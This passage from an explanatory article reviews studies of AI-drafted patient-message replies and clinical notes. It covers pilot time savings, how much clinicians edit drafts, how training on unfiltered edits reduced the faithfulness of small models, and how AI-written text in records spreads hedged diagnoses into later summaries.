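The average time per reply rose by 12 seconds from a baseline of more than four minutes, which was not a significant change. The 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot nevertheless reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. The pilot had no comparison group, so the drafts may not be the reason. Physicians in the later Stanford pilot of discharge summaries also felt a larger benefit than the logs showed.

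San Diego's pilot, also in 2023, did have comparison groups. It randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and 70 colleagues who did not take part were further controls. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports that drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and the length of replies by 17.9%, but did not significantly change the time spent writing replies.

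In the group that got drafts immediately, median reading time rose by only 5 seconds, from 26 to 31. The extra time could mean that physicians were checking the drafts, but one draft printed in the paper has 103 words, which would take about 25 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Physicians must often have skimmed or skipped the drafts, or read them only after starting the reply, when the time counted as writing.

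*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analyzed logs from 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. Overall use of the AI drafts was 19.4%. Revising the prompts raised use from 12% to 20%, which shows that staff found the new drafts more usable, but not that the drafts contained fewer errors.

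The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. If the 19.4% usage rate covers only answered messages, staff used about 4% of all drafts. Turnaround time fell by 6.76%. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that this is about 20 seconds per message and that the effort of reviewing drafts may offset the gain.

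### How much editing a draft would need

Edit logs exist only where clinicians already use a drafting tool. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing drafts would need at Dartmouth's hospital system, which did not use the models on live messages. About 144,000 of the study's 146,000 conversations were used for training, and the scores come from three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

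For each message, software compared the model's draft with a reply that a clinician had written. It counted the content that matched, the content the clinician would have to add to the draft and the content they would have to delete from it. It then combined the counts into an F1 score, treating additions as misses and deletions as false alarms.

On the 100 messages, the best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 when its prompt described the themes that clinicians cover in replies. A much smaller model the team trained scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in clinicians' edits.

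That 26% reduction is relative to deleting a useless draft of the same length and then writing the reply, not to starting from a blank page. Gemini's drafts covered 43% of the content in clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' own content matched. For a reply with 100 pieces of content, the draft would therefore have about 215, of which 43 match. The clinician would have to add 57 and delete 172, a total of 229 edits, compared with 100 when starting from a blank page. Deleting a sentence is much easier than writing one, so the draft might still save effort, but the 26% reduction isn't evidence that it would.

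Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author quoted by Dartmouth, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. The team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

A comparison between clinicians is the most useful result for interpreting edit logs. When one clinician's reply served as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly below the best models. Clinicians would apparently rewrite most of each other's replies, so a large share of their edits to AI drafts must reflect differences in judgment and style that would exist even if the drafts had no errors.

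Some differences between AI drafts and clinicians' replies matter to patients. Questions about symptoms appeared in 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. In one case Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the drug might require a change to her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A measure of how much text changed counts that question the same as a new greeting of equal length.

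### Turning edits into training data

Every edited draft gives a developer two texts, the model's draft and the version a clinician approved. The simplest way to use them is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to produce the approved text from the original input. This training treats everything in the approved text as correct.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examine what can go wrong. Several of them worked or interned at Abridge, the company behind the scribe at Akron Children's Hospital. To see how clinicians edit, they used a private collection of 30,000 visits documented with a commercial scribe between 2023 and 2026, and looked at the part of each note that gives the diagnosis and plan. They split the changes into single edits, each with one purpose, and classified them by three questions:

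- *Does the edit change medical content?* Correcting a fact or adding a missing one does, while switching to bullet points doesn't.
- *Does the model's input support the change?* An edit is grounded if it does and ungrounded if it doesn't.
- *Would clinicians in general want it?* The paper calls such edits global, and those that reflect one clinician's or group's habits personal.

An edit can be true but ungrounded, meaning that nothing in the model's input supports it. One draft in the San Diego pilot offered to prescribe a patient a 1.75 mg dose. Citing the pharmacy, the physician replaced the offer with a concern that this dose could not be split. If the model's input contained nothing from the pharmacy, training on that reply could teach a model to invent conversations with pharmacists in other patients' drafts.

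Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and an author reviewed 20 visits and confirmed 80%, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With only 20 visits, the 95% interval for the 80% runs from about 58% to 92%, so the estimate could be from 33% to 52%. Any notes with ungrounded edits that the model missed would raise the estimate.

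### What the training experiment found

No public collection of clinicians' edits exists, so the team simulated one from 5,821 older hospital stays. Three small language models each drafted a hospital course for every stay that wasn't too long for that model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had originally written, first in content and then in style. Nurse practitioners judged 25 of the simulated edits, and most of them considered each edit reasonable.

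The team fine-tuned each small model on the edited versions of its own drafts. The table shows results before and after training on all the edits. The overlap score (0 to 1) compares medical terms with those in the clinician's summary. The accuracy score (1 to 5) measures agreement with the patient's earlier notes.

| Model | Overlap with clinician's summary | Accuracy against the notes |
|---|---|---|
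| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

All three models wrote summaries that were more similar to clinicians' but less faithful to the record. A developer who measured only similarity would have seen an improvement.

To fix this, the team used GPT-5.5 to classify each edit and undid the ungrounded ones before training. The models then kept much of the gain in overlap with little or no loss of accuracy. For one model, the classifications of edits as grounded or ungrounded matched clinicians' in only 78% of 150 cases. Classifications of edits as personal or not matched experts' in only 13 of 25 cases, so removing personal edits as well was closer to guesswork.

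Nurse practitioners also compared summaries of ten stays without knowing which model had written which. The original model's summaries were better grounded than those of the model trained on all the edits in eight of the ten. A model trained without the ungrounded edits wrote summaries that were at least as well grounded as the original's in nine.

These results are good evidence that unfiltered edits can make a model less accurate, at least for small models and simulated edits. They may exaggerate the problem, because the old hospital records lack some of the notes that the original clinicians could read. The danger they show comes from information that clinicians add, which is a separate problem from errors that clinicians overlook.

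### What missed errors could teach

Fine-tuning a model on final documents trains it to reproduce any errors that survived review. In the pediatric emergency trial that Yesil describes, doctors corrected 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). The signed documents still contained four unsupported additions and 16 wrong expansions, and all 20 errors would count as approved text if a model were trained on those documents.

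The corrections would also mislead a developer who used them to decide what to fix. Unsupported additions account for 18 of the 24 corrections. They would therefore seem three times as common as wrong expansions, even though the model made equal numbers of both.

Training on these documents would not necessarily make the errors more common. Suppose a new model repeats each kind of error as often as it appears in the training documents, and catch rates stay the same. For every 100 errors of each kind in the original drafts, the next model would make 18 unsupported additions and 73 wrong expansions, and the model after that would make about 3 and 53. Both kinds would decline, but wrong expansions would soon make up nearly all the remaining errors.

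The decline could stall if the model favors whatever text is most common. Suppose the model always spells out "MS" as "multiple sclerosis" in a certain kind of note where it means mitral stenosis. If doctors correct 27% of these errors, 73% of the training documents still contain the wrong disease, and a model that picks the most common version will keep writing it. At a catch rate above 50%, such as 82%, the right disease would be in the majority and the error could disappear.

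Some methods train the model to prefer the final document to the draft. Wording that is the same in both contributes little to the comparison, so training would neither clearly encourage nor clearly discourage an error the clinician missed.

All of this is inferred from the trial's catch rates. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Seegmiller and colleagues tested what a model learns from errors that reviewers miss. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 was instructed to correct every statement that conflicted with the clinician's summary and add every missing detail, but a real clinician would overlook some of these conflicts and omissions.

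The simulated edits probably left some unsupported additions in place. GPT-5.5 was given only the draft and the clinician's summary, and was instructed to keep most specific findings that appeared only in the draft. An invented finding could therefore remain in the training text. The filter would not have removed it, because the filter only undoes edits and that sentence had none.

Researchers could test this directly with the same data by leaving out a chosen share of the corrections, training a model on the resulting data, and counting how often it repeats the uncorrected errors. Jeong and colleagues did something similar with ungrounded edits and found that the trained model became more faithful as they removed more of them.

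A hospital that plants test errors in routine drafts could estimate the total number of each kind of error by dividing clinicians' corrections by the catch rate for that kind. For example, 18 corrections at an 82% catch rate and 6 corrections at a 27% catch rate both give an estimate of about 22 errors. The developer would then know which problems are common, but not which documents contain the missed errors. To keep those errors out of the training data, someone would have to check the text that clinicians left unchanged.

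### When later models read the notes

An error that survives editing can affect later drafts even if no model is trained on it, because models that write summaries read the patient's earlier notes. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this by adding AI-written text to records from 300 hospital stays that predate language models, then having seven models write hospital courses from those records.

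One experiment tested *note bloat*, the buildup of redundant text in a record. The team inserted either AI-written summaries of the earlier notes or the same length of copied human text or boilerplate. When inserted text made up half the record, another model rated the resulting hospital courses 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.59).

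This effect is modest, about half the variation between repeated runs on the same record. But in a test where inserted text made up a quarter of the record, AI summaries made all seven models' output less similar to the clinician's hospital course. Having an AI reword copied human notes made no detectable difference, so the harm seems to come from the summaries' content, not their wording.

The other experiment was about overconfident diagnosis. The team chose a diagnosis that was not in the patient's record and had a model add it to a note as an unconfirmed possibility. The comparison record had the same AI-reworded passage without the diagnosis.

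The main model tested carried the diagnosis into its hospital course in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. The difference was not statistically significant. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models almost always described a carried-over diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

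A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and considered only 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reached the later summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The 24 pairs were too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that a diagnosis can do harm even if it stays hedged.

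No clinician corrected the added text before the models read it, so the experiments show what happens to errors that clinicians have missed in review. They also involved only one round of reading and writing, while a real chart may go through many.

The error is harder for a clinician to find in the later summary than in the original draft. Once someone signs a note with an unsupported diagnosis, the diagnosis becomes part of the source record, so a later draft that repeats it will match its source. A link from the repeated diagnosis to the chart would take the clinician to a signed note that mentions it.
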